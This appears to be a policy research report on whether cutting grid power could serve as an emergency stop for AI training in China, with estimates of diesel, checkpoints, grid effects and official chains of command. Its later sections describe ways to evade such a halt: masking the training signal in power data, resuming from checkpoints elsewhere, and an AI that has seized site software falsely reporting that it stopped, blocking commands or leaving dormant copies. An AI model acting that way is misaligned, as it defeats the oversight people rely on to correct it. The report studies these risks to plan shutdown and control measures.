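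### Fuel for a 100 MW site

A large diesel generator burns about 0.26 liters for each kilowatt-hour. For the 100 MW site, the sum is:

100,000 kW × 0.26 liters per kWh = 26,000 liters an hour

26,000 liters × 12 hours = 312,000 liters

A fuel rate of about 0.26 liters of diesel per kWh is consistent with what GDS paid for backup power in 2021. At that rate, its 1.95 yuan per kWh is 7.5 yuan per liter, a little above the pump price of diesel at the time.

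A large road tanker holds very roughly 30,000 liters, so the site would need one about every 70 minutes, day and night. The table repeats this calculation for VNET's campus at full load and for a gigawatt site like the one DeepSeek plans.

| Site | Liters an hour | Liters for 12 hours | Tankers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 26,000 | 312,000 | 21 |
| 265 MW | 69,000 | 827,000 | 55 |
| 1 GW | 260,000 | 3.1 million | 208 |

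Keeping the 100 MW site supplied with diesel would be difficult but possible if the operator has contracts in place and the roads are open. The first tankers would have to leave within hours. A gigawatt site would need a tanker every seven minutes, and few local suppliers could arrange that at short notice. In a regional shortage, hospitals, factories and other data centers would be ordering diesel too.

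An operator can make the fuel last much longer by pausing the training run and powering only storage, network and some cooling. At a load of perhaps 5 MW, the same 312,000 liters would last about ten days, or somewhat less because generators are less efficient at low load.

### How much work an abrupt cut destroys

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the running averages used to adjust them, and the run's position in its training data. Operators save one at regular intervals because large clusters break down often, and the failure of a single chip can stop the whole job. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025).

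The 100 MW site would hold about 65,000 such chips, counting their servers and cooling. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the average time between failures of one common AI chip at 80,000 to 100,000 hours. Taking the lower figure, the chance of at least one chip failing in any three hours is:

1 − e^(−3 × 65,000 ÷ 80,000) ≈ 91%

Power failures are also among the ordinary causes of interruptions. *GoCkpt* (2025) describes a large run that restarted more than 105 times, for reasons including overheating, power outages and software errors, and never went longer than 2.8 days without stopping. Cutting the power line would thus cause a longer interruption of a kind the software already handles routinely.

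How often to save is a trade-off. If a save takes time δ, the interval between saves is T, and the average time between failures is M, the share of time lost is approximately:

δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work the cluster has to repeat, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when T = √(2δM).

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies this to a training run on 504 chips that failed every 56.2 hours on average. In one phase the operators saved every 2.2 hours and lost about 2% of their time to failures. That interval was about three times the optimum, which implies that a save took well under a minute. With the same save time, the optimal interval on a cluster that fails every three hours would be about ten minutes. Larger runs fail more often, so their operators have reason to save more often,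 and a sudden power cut then destroys less progress.

The study also found that a run lost three to six minutes when operators stopped it just after a checkpoint, and two to three hours when it failed unexpectedly late in the interval between checkpoints. The average loss over 23 stops was 0.98 hours.

The same contrast applies to power cuts. Orderly power use comes with at least a day's notice, so the operator can save a checkpoint and stop minutes before the deadline. An emergency line cut comes without notice. The table applies these figures to the 65,000 chips at the 100 MW site, priced at about $9 per chip-hour. That rate is implied by the cost estimate in *Checkmate* (2025), which is based on Google Cloud's prices.

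| Event | Work lost, hours | Chip-hours | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut announced a day ahead | 0.05–0.1 | 3,000–6,500 | $30,000–60,000 |
| Abrupt cut, checkpoint every 30 minutes | 0.25 on average | 16,000 | $140,000 |
| Abrupt cut, checkpoint every 2.2 hours | 1.1 on average | 72,000 | $630,000 |
| One day without power | 24 | 1.6 million | $14 million |

Advance warning of a power cut saves the operator at most a few hours of computing. The operator loses far more to idle time, which is the same with or without warning.

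Batteries further reduce the work lost in a sudden power cut, because they give the operator a few minutes to save a checkpoint. A checkpoint for a model of Llama 3's size is about 5 terabytes, at 12 bytes for each of 405 billion parameters. Writing it within 15 minutes takes about 5.4 gigabytes per second, which is modest for the storage of a cluster this large. A site whose software saves automatically when the grid fails would lose only minutes of work, provided that its servers, storage network and pumps all have batteries.

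Some of the newest recovery methods would help less in a power cut than their results suggest. *PHOENIX* (2026) replaces failed machines while the job is running, so the job doesn't have to restart fully or repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. This works when one server fails, but presumably not when all of them do. *GoCkpt* reports that Google's PaLM run took snapshots in memory every ten minutes and full saves less often. Memory loses its contents without power, so only the full saves would be usable after a complete blackout.

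### Continuing the run, there or elsewhere

Disks and flash drives keep their data without electricity, so the last full checkpoint survives the cut. Beijing's draft standard would require storage in AI computing centers to support resuming interrupted training. The storage would also have to keep either duplicates of data or spare coded fragments that the system can use to rebuild a lost file.

When the power returns, the operator has to restart the cooling and servers, replace whatever has failed, reconnect the chips and load the checkpoint. *FFTrainer* reports that rebuilding the connections alone can take 1,000 seconds for 2,048 chips, and only then can each process load its part of the model. A cold start of an entire campus seems likely to delay training by several hours to a day.

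The run can also continue at another site, because the checkpoint is just a set of files. Sending 5 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes a little over an hour. The operator has to copy the files before the site loses power, or carry the drives out by hand.

Finding suitable chips is harder than moving the files. A replacement cluster of similar size would have to be idle, or its owner would have to stop other work. Software written for one manufacturer's chips also runs poorly or not at all on another's. 李 and 王 (2026) wrote in *算电协同新变局*, for the rating agency Dagong, that differences in programming interfaces and drivers make it inefficient to move computing between platforms in China. A run from a Huawei cluster could move most easily to another Huawei cluster, though it would be slower on a smaller one.

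A power cut stops a model from improving, but the partly trained model is still usable. Anyone with the checkpoint can run it on a few servers, which need a tiny fraction of the power that training takes.

### Supply that bypasses the public grid

Some data centers have power sources besides the grid company's lines. If one of these sources could power the site by itself, cutting the lines would not shut the site down.

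Zhongjin Data's site in Ulanqab is the clearest Chinese example of a data center that uses wind and solar power. It draws an average of 97 MW from its own wind and solar project, whose output depends on the weather. The average storage project in China can discharge for 2.58 hours, according to Dagong's analysts. If Zhongjin's 45 MW of batteries are typical, they hold about 116 MWh and could replace less than half of that 97 MW for about two and a half hours. Replacing all of it for a full day without wind or sun would take 2,330 MWh, about 20 times what the batteries would hold.

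The wind and solar plant can also produce more than the data center uses. 李 and 王 cite an estimate that a data center relying on a direct link alone, without coordinated scheduling, might use less than half of the plant's output. The rest has to go to the grid or be wasted. Such projects therefore need the grid to supply power on calm nights and to buy the surplus on windy days.

Most wind and solar equipment follows the voltage and frequency that the grid sets, and shuts down when they disappear. To run without the grid, a site needs batteries or generators that can set voltage and frequency themselves. Chinese policy encourages batteries that support the grid, and these would also make a site better able to run without it.

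**Companies' own power stations.** A coal or gas plant on the site could replace the grid completely. Chinese heavy industry has used its own coal plants for decades, although most of them also have a grid connection. *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* (Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield) reports that a new data center in the United States or Europe can wait more than five years for a connection, and that some AI companies are turning to their own supply. Operators in northern Hebei, where large connections take three to five years, have a similar incentive to generate their own power. Where there is a gas network, Vertiv recommends gas plants that supply both power and cooling. An on-site plant would need official approval and steady fuel, so the data center would depend on a coal or gas supplier instead of the grid company.

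**Nuclear power.** GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026) reports that the action plan of April 2026 tells officials to explore supplying computing facilities directly from nuclear and hydrogen plants. A working nuclear connection is a long way off, because China's nuclear power stations are on the coast while the largest training clusters are moving inland, and a new reactor takes at least five years to build.

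For now, none of these sources makes a large Chinese AI site independent of the grid for long. The Guangdong standard allows renewable power as the main supply, with the grid or diesel generators as backup. If a wind-powered site used the grid as backup, a line cut would not affect it until the wind dropped. It would then lose power unless it also had diesel generators.

### Other users on the same line

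Switching off a power line affects everything it supplies. On a campus with several tenants, one connection may feed a training cluster, an online shop's servers and a hospital's records system. The grid company cannot cut power to just one of them from the substation.

An operator short of diesel would stop the training first and give most of the backup power to the other tenants, because customers notice within seconds when an online service fails, while nobody outside the company notices a paused run. A power cut could therefore affect training more than the data center's other work, though an operator that cared most about the run could keep it going instead.

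The damage would spread further if a dispatcher shut down a whole substation. In Horinger, that could cut power to both an AI campus and the Agricultural Bank's data center nearby, if they share a substation. The bank could run on its generators until the fuel ran out, but smaller users might have no backup power. 李 and 王 warn that power disturbances at AI computing centers could set off a chain of failures in important information services.

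### Damage to the hardware

Huawei's *Data Center “Power Defense War”* (2025) lists hardware damage among the effects of sudden outages. Huawei sells equipment that prevents such damage, so the paper is weak evidence of how often it happens. Chips normally switch themselves off before heat destroys them. The more common losses are probably power supplies and drives that fail when the equipment restarts. With tens of thousands of servers, even a small failure rate would mean days of repairs.

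In the north, a long power cut in winter could also damage the cooling system. The Guangdong standard requires freeze protection for water-cooled systems in cold regions, and allows antifreeze in the liquid that cools the chips. In Ulanqab, where nights can fall below −20°C, pipes could burst at a site that had no antifreeze and lost power for several days. Officials who wanted to stop the computing would therefore have a reason to leave the site enough electricity for heating and pumps.

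### The shock to the grid

When a large user suddenly stops drawing electricity, power plants produce too much. Nearby customers may see the voltage jump or dip, according to NVIDIA's *新的 GB300 NVL72 功能如何为 AI 提供稳定的动力*. In *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) warn that training loads can go from full to nearly idle in fractions of a second and that, in the worst case, this could cause a blackout for millions of Americans.

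The best-documented case is much milder. In July 2024, a faulty line in Virginia caused a series of voltage dips within about a minute and a half. Protective equipment at data centers in the area switched them to backup power, and about 1,500 MW of load left the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability there, found that frequency rose only slightly, from 60 to about 60.05 hertz. Voltage rose enough that operators had to adjust equipment to bring it down. There was no blackout, but staff had to reconnect the data centers by hand.

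VNET's campus at full load is less than a fifth of that size, so the grid could almost certainly cope with losing it. Switching off all the internet data services in Ulanqab, which average about 0.9 GW of load, would be more serious on the much smaller grid of western Inner Mongolia, even with its links to neighboring provinces. Unlike the operators in Virginia, a dispatcher who planned the cut could turn down power plants beforehand and switch off the sites one after another.

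After a power cut, a dispatch center would have to reconnect a gigawatt of data centers in stages because, according to NVIDIA, power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Meanwhile, the data centers' operators would recharge batteries and restart cooling.

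## Could a power cut serve as an emergency stop for AI training?

A power cut could probably stop a training run at one known Chinese site within a day. At a site without generators, the run would stop about 15 minutes after the grid supply ended. Stopping every large run in the country this way would be much harder, because officials would have to choose the sites, deal with the generators at each one and keep smaller clusters from taking over the work. An order to the operator would usually be faster and do less harm, so a power cut is mainly useful against an operator that refuses the order or that officials cannot trust.

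### The argument and the objections

The argument for using the grid as an emergency stop rests on four claims. The state owns the grid. Training needs large sites, which are few and easy to see. A dispatcher can disconnect a site without its operator's help. The state has already used the grid to end unwanted computing, when it closed the cryptocurrency mines.

The state owns the grid, but the newest data centers get much of their electricity elsewhere. The green technology company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 GW. More than 80% of its electricity comes through direct connections to green sources, according to Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026). On a windy day, the campus might keep most of its power after a dispatcher switched off the public lines, so officials would also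 have to order the wind farms to disconnect, which would delay the cut but not prevent it.

Whether large sites are few and visible depends on what counts as a large training run. Proposals for international limits usually measure a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips perform. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which prohibit training above a set amount. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

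An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. For a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the lowest limit works out at:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million) ≈ 320 chips

| Limit | H100 chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Load, including cooling | Sites that could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.5 MW | Any mid-sized computer room with AI chips |
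| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 5 MW | Many ordinary data centers |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 500 MW | A few giant campuses |

A grid company could easily identify every site capable of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in that time, but it could not pick out a 10²⁴ FLOP run, which needs less power than many factories.

Officials also have to know which site is hosting the training run. In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The ministry mainly wants to find spare capacity and put it to use, so its system probably shows how busy a site is but not what is being trained there.

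Fast measurements of a site's power could help show whether it is training AI. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as a load that pulses in a regular rhythm, about once a second in one example, while a site that answers users' questions has no such rhythm. But an operator could remove this signal by smoothing the load around that one frequency, leaving the rest of the power curve unchanged, so the test would work less well on operators trying to hide their training.

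A grid dispatcher can switch off the lines to a data center without the operator's help, but this does not stop the computing if the site has generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a power cut as an emergency measure and specifies that the data center must lose both its primary and its backup supply. To cut the backup supply without the operator's cooperation, officials would have to enter the site, or have the police turn away fuel tankers and wait for the stored diesel to run out.

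The mining shutdown is a weak precedent, because the mines had neither the generators nor the political support that a large AI developer has.

### Halting one run at one site

Suppose a company is using a 100 MW site in Ulanqab for a single training run, and the central government decides to stop it by cutting the power. No known Chinese plan covers this case, so the table reconstructs the steps from the normal chain of command. The times are rough estimates.

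| Time after the decision | Who acts | Effect on the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The central leadership instructs the Inner Mongolia government | None |
| 1–3 hours | Regional officials send a written order to Inner Mongolia Power and call the operator | Stops if the operator gives in |
| 2–5 hours | The dispatch center turns down power plants and switches off every line to the site | Continues on batteries |
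| 15 minutes later | Nobody | Stops if the site has no generators |
| 4–8 hours | Police and local officials turn back fuel tankers and tell staff to shut down the generators | Stops if the staff obey |
| 14–17 hours | Nobody | Stops when the stored diesel runs out |

The regional government is essential here because it owns Inner Mongolia Power. In a province that State Grid serves, Beijing could go through State Grid's headquarters instead, and the provincial government would have less opportunity to delay a power cut.

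Most of the delay in stopping a training run comes before and after the power line is cut. The delay hardly matters for a long run. If a run was due to last 90 days, an extra day would let the company complete about 1% more of it. But a small run could finish on backup diesel. A 100 MW site can power about 65,000 H100 chips, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours, while the diesel would last 12. A delay would also be dangerous if a partly trained model was already doing harm, for example by attacking other computers, because it could continue until the diesel ran out.

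A power cut can stop an AI developer's computing without affecting other users only if the developer is the sole user of the campus. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* stresses the importance of keeping AI chips separate from other important computing.

A power cut would stop all computing at the site once backup power ran out, but the company would still have its checkpoint. Officials would also have to secure the storage, or the company could continue the run at another of its sites. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that many cloud firms in Southeast Asia offer Chinese customers remote access, so the company could also continue the run on rented machines abroad.

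The grid company could physically leave the lines off indefinitely, but doing so would get harder politically and legally every week, because the company's losses would mount and officials would have to keep justifying the cut as an emergency.

A power cut is easy to reverse. If officials turned out to be wrong about the danger, the company could load its checkpoint and resume training within about a day of reconnection. It would have lost time and money but very little of the model's progress.

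### Halting every large run in the country

A national halt would need more steps and many more people:

1. The central leadership decides what counts as a large run, and the State Council instructs the ministries and provinces.
2. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology draws up a list of sites, and the grid companies add their load records.
3. Ministries and provincial officials tell the companies to save a checkpoint and stop.
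4. The dispatch centers of State Grid, China Southern Grid and Inner Mongolia Power check which loads have fallen and cut off the sites that are still drawing full power.
5. Police and local officials go to each site that might be running on generators.
6. Inspectors search for smaller clusters and for training hidden among other work.

In this sequence, officials cut power only to companies that ignore the order. In the fourth step, however, they could not reliably tell from grid data which sites had complied. The 2026 load trials showed that a site that starts its generators looks the same to a dispatcher as one that has stopped computing. Inspectors would therefore also have to visit the sites that appeared to comply.

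Sichuan gave its officials two days to close 26 cryptocurrency mines, all in that province. China had 42 clusters of around 10,000 chips or more at the end of 2025 and presumably has more now, spread across several provinces and three grid companies. If officials had a list of the known sites ready in advance, they might stop them in one to three days. Finding the smaller clusters would take months. Officials have still not found all the cryptocurrency mines five years after the ban on mining.

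The grid could absorb the loss of load if dispatchers planned it. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2026, China Daily reports, where 1 EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the figure counts operations in the same way as the H100's peak rate, then:

2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 million H100 chips

2.2 million × 1.54 kW ≈ 3.4 GW

Chips half as efficient would draw 6.7 GW, about as much as the factories that Sichuan closed in 2022 used. That figure covers all AI computing at full power, so training would be only part of it. Even 6.7 GW is less than 0.5% of China's record load.

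A sudden, uncoordinated loss of data center load would be riskier. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) cites the loss of more than 3 GW in Virginia as a reason to regulate how data centers behave on the grid. The risk would be greatest in western Inner Mongolia, where dispatchers would have to cut the sites one after another.

The biggest problem would be stopping training without stopping other services, because many sites both train models and run finished ones that businesses across the country now depend on. Officials could limit the damage by starting with the inland hubs, where training is concentrating. But switching off every large AI site at once would also shut down customer service, software tools and any parts of hospitals and government offices that rely on the same machines.

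How fully a power cut would halt training depends on the compute limit. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, officials could cover every capable site with a short list, although a company could still spread a run over more time or try to link several smaller sites. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would miss most of the sites that could host a prohibited run.

Power cuts alone could not sustain a national halt to AI training for long. The country needs its data centers for other work, so officials would soon have to restore power. From then on, they would need inspectors or technical controls to make sure the chips did only permitted work. Dispatchers would reconnect the sites in stages, probably over several days. Companies that had saved their checkpoints could then resume training where they left off, which would limit the losses from a false alarm but would also let a dangerous training run continue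 if nobody had dealt with the danger.

### Why officials might support or resist a halt

China's central government wants much more computing. The industry ministry's plan for 2026–2030 aims for 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity by the end of 2030, about 4.5 times the level of June 2026. It also aims for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure. The NDRC cites estimates that the computing network will bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment over the same period, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). A national halt would leave much of this infrastructure idle.

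The leadership also wants to be able to intervene. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Version 2.0 of China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework does not make clear who would operate these controls.

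Beijing would probably favor a halt if an AI system was disrupting payments or public order, or if a company defied the government. Stopping one company's training run would do the state little harm and would demonstrate its authority. A national halt because of a predicted danger is much less likely while American companies keep training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone before a Chinese company caught up. Because China is behind, its leaders would have even less reason to pause alone. An agreement that stopped training in both countries would remove much of that objection.

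Provincial and city governments have more to lose from a halt and less to gain. More than a dozen firms have projects planned in Ulanqab, Global Times reports, and electricity for data centers in nearby Hohhot costs a third of what it does in Beijing. Local officials attracted these companies with cheap power and fast construction, and in a halt they would lose tax revenue, jobs and customers for their wind farms. They would probably ask for exemptions or carry out the order slowly. Inner Mongolia took only mild measures against its cryptocurrency mines until the NDRC criticized it publicly. Local officials would cooperate more readily if the central government tied the result to their careers or if the data centers were taking electricity from homes and factories during a shortage.

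Grid companies are legally required to supply their customers and have built expensive infrastructure to do so. The manager of a small city's grid would also worry about blame, since the loss of one large campus could officially count as a blackout. The manager would therefore want a written order from a senior official before cutting off a campus, but might welcome a cut if the campus's load was endangering the grid, because protecting the grid takes priority over supplying any one customer.

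A power cut could also cause a dispute between state-owned companies. The telecom company China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 GW of AI data centers, according to China Daily. SASAC oversees both China Mobile and State Grid. If State Grid cut off one of China Mobile's sites, each company could appeal to senior officials.

This problem also exists outside China. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, as saying that incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch even where one is easy to build. Shutting down a system disrupts operations and hurts competitiveness, and whoever orders it has to act before knowing all the facts.

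### What researchers say about cutting the power

Researchers mostly agree that cutting power would stop AI in known data centers but not AI that has spread beyond them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call it relatively straightforward to shut down AI confined to data centers, but they are unsure whether a system that has spread to many personal computers could be shut down at all. For that case they suggest research into extreme measures, such as switching off parts of the electrical grid or using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area.

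Vermeer similarly told Hall that a cutoff switch at one location is "probably technically trivial", since somebody only has to unplug a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. His RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers an AI that is already distributed around the world and examines three responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized "tool AI" that would fight the rogue system. It does not examine cutting the power to data centers, presumably because such an AI would not depend on a few of them.

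The most direct study is about the United States. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". They argue that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough and might not be able to find the hardware. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection.

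Backup power is just as much of an obstacle in China. Hardware used for training is easier to find than the hardware Colgan and colleagues studied, which runs finished models at smaller, more numerous and less visible sites. The legal obstacle is also smaller in practice in China, since a grid company there would be unlikely to refuse a clear order from the central leadership.

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, when the developer cannot or will not stop it. A training run at a known Chinese campus fits that description well. They add that a power cut is unlikely to work on a system that can set itself up on other machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

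Other researchers object that power cuts are too blunt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by severity. It puts shutting down power infrastructure in the most severe class, for cases where a government accepts catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher means whole power systems, which also keep life-support equipment running. Cutting the line to one campus does far less harm and seems closer to the middle of the three classes, which includes denying an AI system its computing infrastructure.

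Gruetzemacher also warns against restoring power too soon. Containment only stops an AI system from operating, so the danger returns if officials relax it before they have removed the threat. A hostile system might also have left dormant copies on other devices. After a power cut stops a training run, somebody therefore has to secure or delete the checkpoints and look for copies before the grid company reconnects the site.

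*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind any off switch: that people can recognize the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Chinese officials are well placed to do the second, at least for very large training runs. Grid data does not help them with the first, because electricity use does not show how dangerous a model is.

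Researchers who draft international agreements treat electricity more as a way to find and check AI sites than as a way to stop them. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. They set this limit low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires, and DeepSeek's R1 model already used about four times as much as the limit. Governments would find AI chips partly by monitoring power consumption, and would allow groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s draw about 25 kW, too little to stand out in electricity records, so the plan also relies on supply chain records, inspections and whistleblowers.

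Barnett and colleagues describe a plan for governments that act only after serious harm has occurred. These governments would first respond to the emergency, with measures such as shutting down data centers, and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. In this plan, a power cut would give governments time to put slower measures in place. Barnett and colleagues see no technical barrier to inspecting data centers or to installing controls such as chip kill switches at the data center level. Tracking chips through secure hardware inside them is much less advanced and has no working prototypes.

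### Compared with an order to the operator

Officials in both China and the United States expect AI companies to do most of the work to stop a dangerous system. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2025, call on providers to prepare for incidents, monitor their systems and act quickly, according to Zhang and colleagues. A proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would have a company disable its own system through technical steps rather than a physical switch, DW reports. OpenAI is developing "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

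Ordering the operator to stop training has advantages over cutting the power. An engineer can save a checkpoint and end the job within minutes without affecting the site's other customers. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can end the job by withdrawing the developer's access to them. Grid dispatchers don't have to adjust power plants, and officials don't have to account for backup diesel generators. However, officials depend on the company to obey and to report truthfully that it has done so.

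Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six escalating steps and put the power cut last because it is the most costly and least precise. The table lists their last four steps with the weakness they see in each, and adds how each step would differ in China.

| Step | Why it might fail in the United States | Difference in China |
|---|---|---|
| The developer shuts down the model | Copies run on machines the developer does not control | Little difference |
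| The data center operator shuts down the site | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Officials can put pressure on the operator at once |
| Telecom companies disconnect the site from the network | Officials have to reach many private companies and may miss a connection | Easier, because state-owned companies run the main networks |
| The grid company cuts the power | Backup power keeps the site running | One grid company supplies each area, but the backup problem is the same |

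If a model is attacking other computers, disconnecting the site from the network is an alternative to a power cut, and it works regardless of how much diesel the site has. It would not stop a training run, which can continue without an outside connection.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI system has compromised the controls, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A power cut helps most when the developer is unwilling. In China the threat alone would often be enough, because a company that expects to lose electricity has good reason to save its work and stop training.

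A power cut is also useful if an AI system has taken over the site's software. The system could falsely report that it had stopped or block the engineers' commands, but the breakers in a grid company's substation are outside the site's network. The protection is only partial, because the site's own computers may control the generators, so staff might have to shut those down by hand. The grid's control systems also need to be secure against the AI system.

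Officials have to agree that a training run is dangerous before they can order a power cut. In China, a small group of leaders could decide this quickly, but they would depend on what the company told them about the model unless their own experts had tested it.

Officials may also want a power cut as proof that a company has stopped training. They cannot easily check this from outside while the chips have power, but chips without electricity cannot train anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that outsiders could confirm a shutdown from the site's power draw, what they know about its backup generation and possibly thermal images. This could matter in an agreement between China and the United States, since neither government would accept the other's word or want foreign inspectors inside its data centers.

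Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a more precise option, according to Hall. Each chip would need a signal from the authorities every minute and would stop without it. Operators could not use generators to get around this control, and officials could stop one cluster without affecting its neighbors. But the chips already in China's data centers would have to be replaced or modified, and Barnett and colleagues consider the technology for such controls immature.

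Until such chips exist, the closest substitute is to send in an inspector with an electrician, who can switch off the racks that hold the training run without affecting the cooling, the storage or the other tenants. Cutting the power line adds almost nothing if the operator lets them in, but if the operator refuses, officials can cut the line first so that the site has only a few hours of diesel left by the time the police enter.
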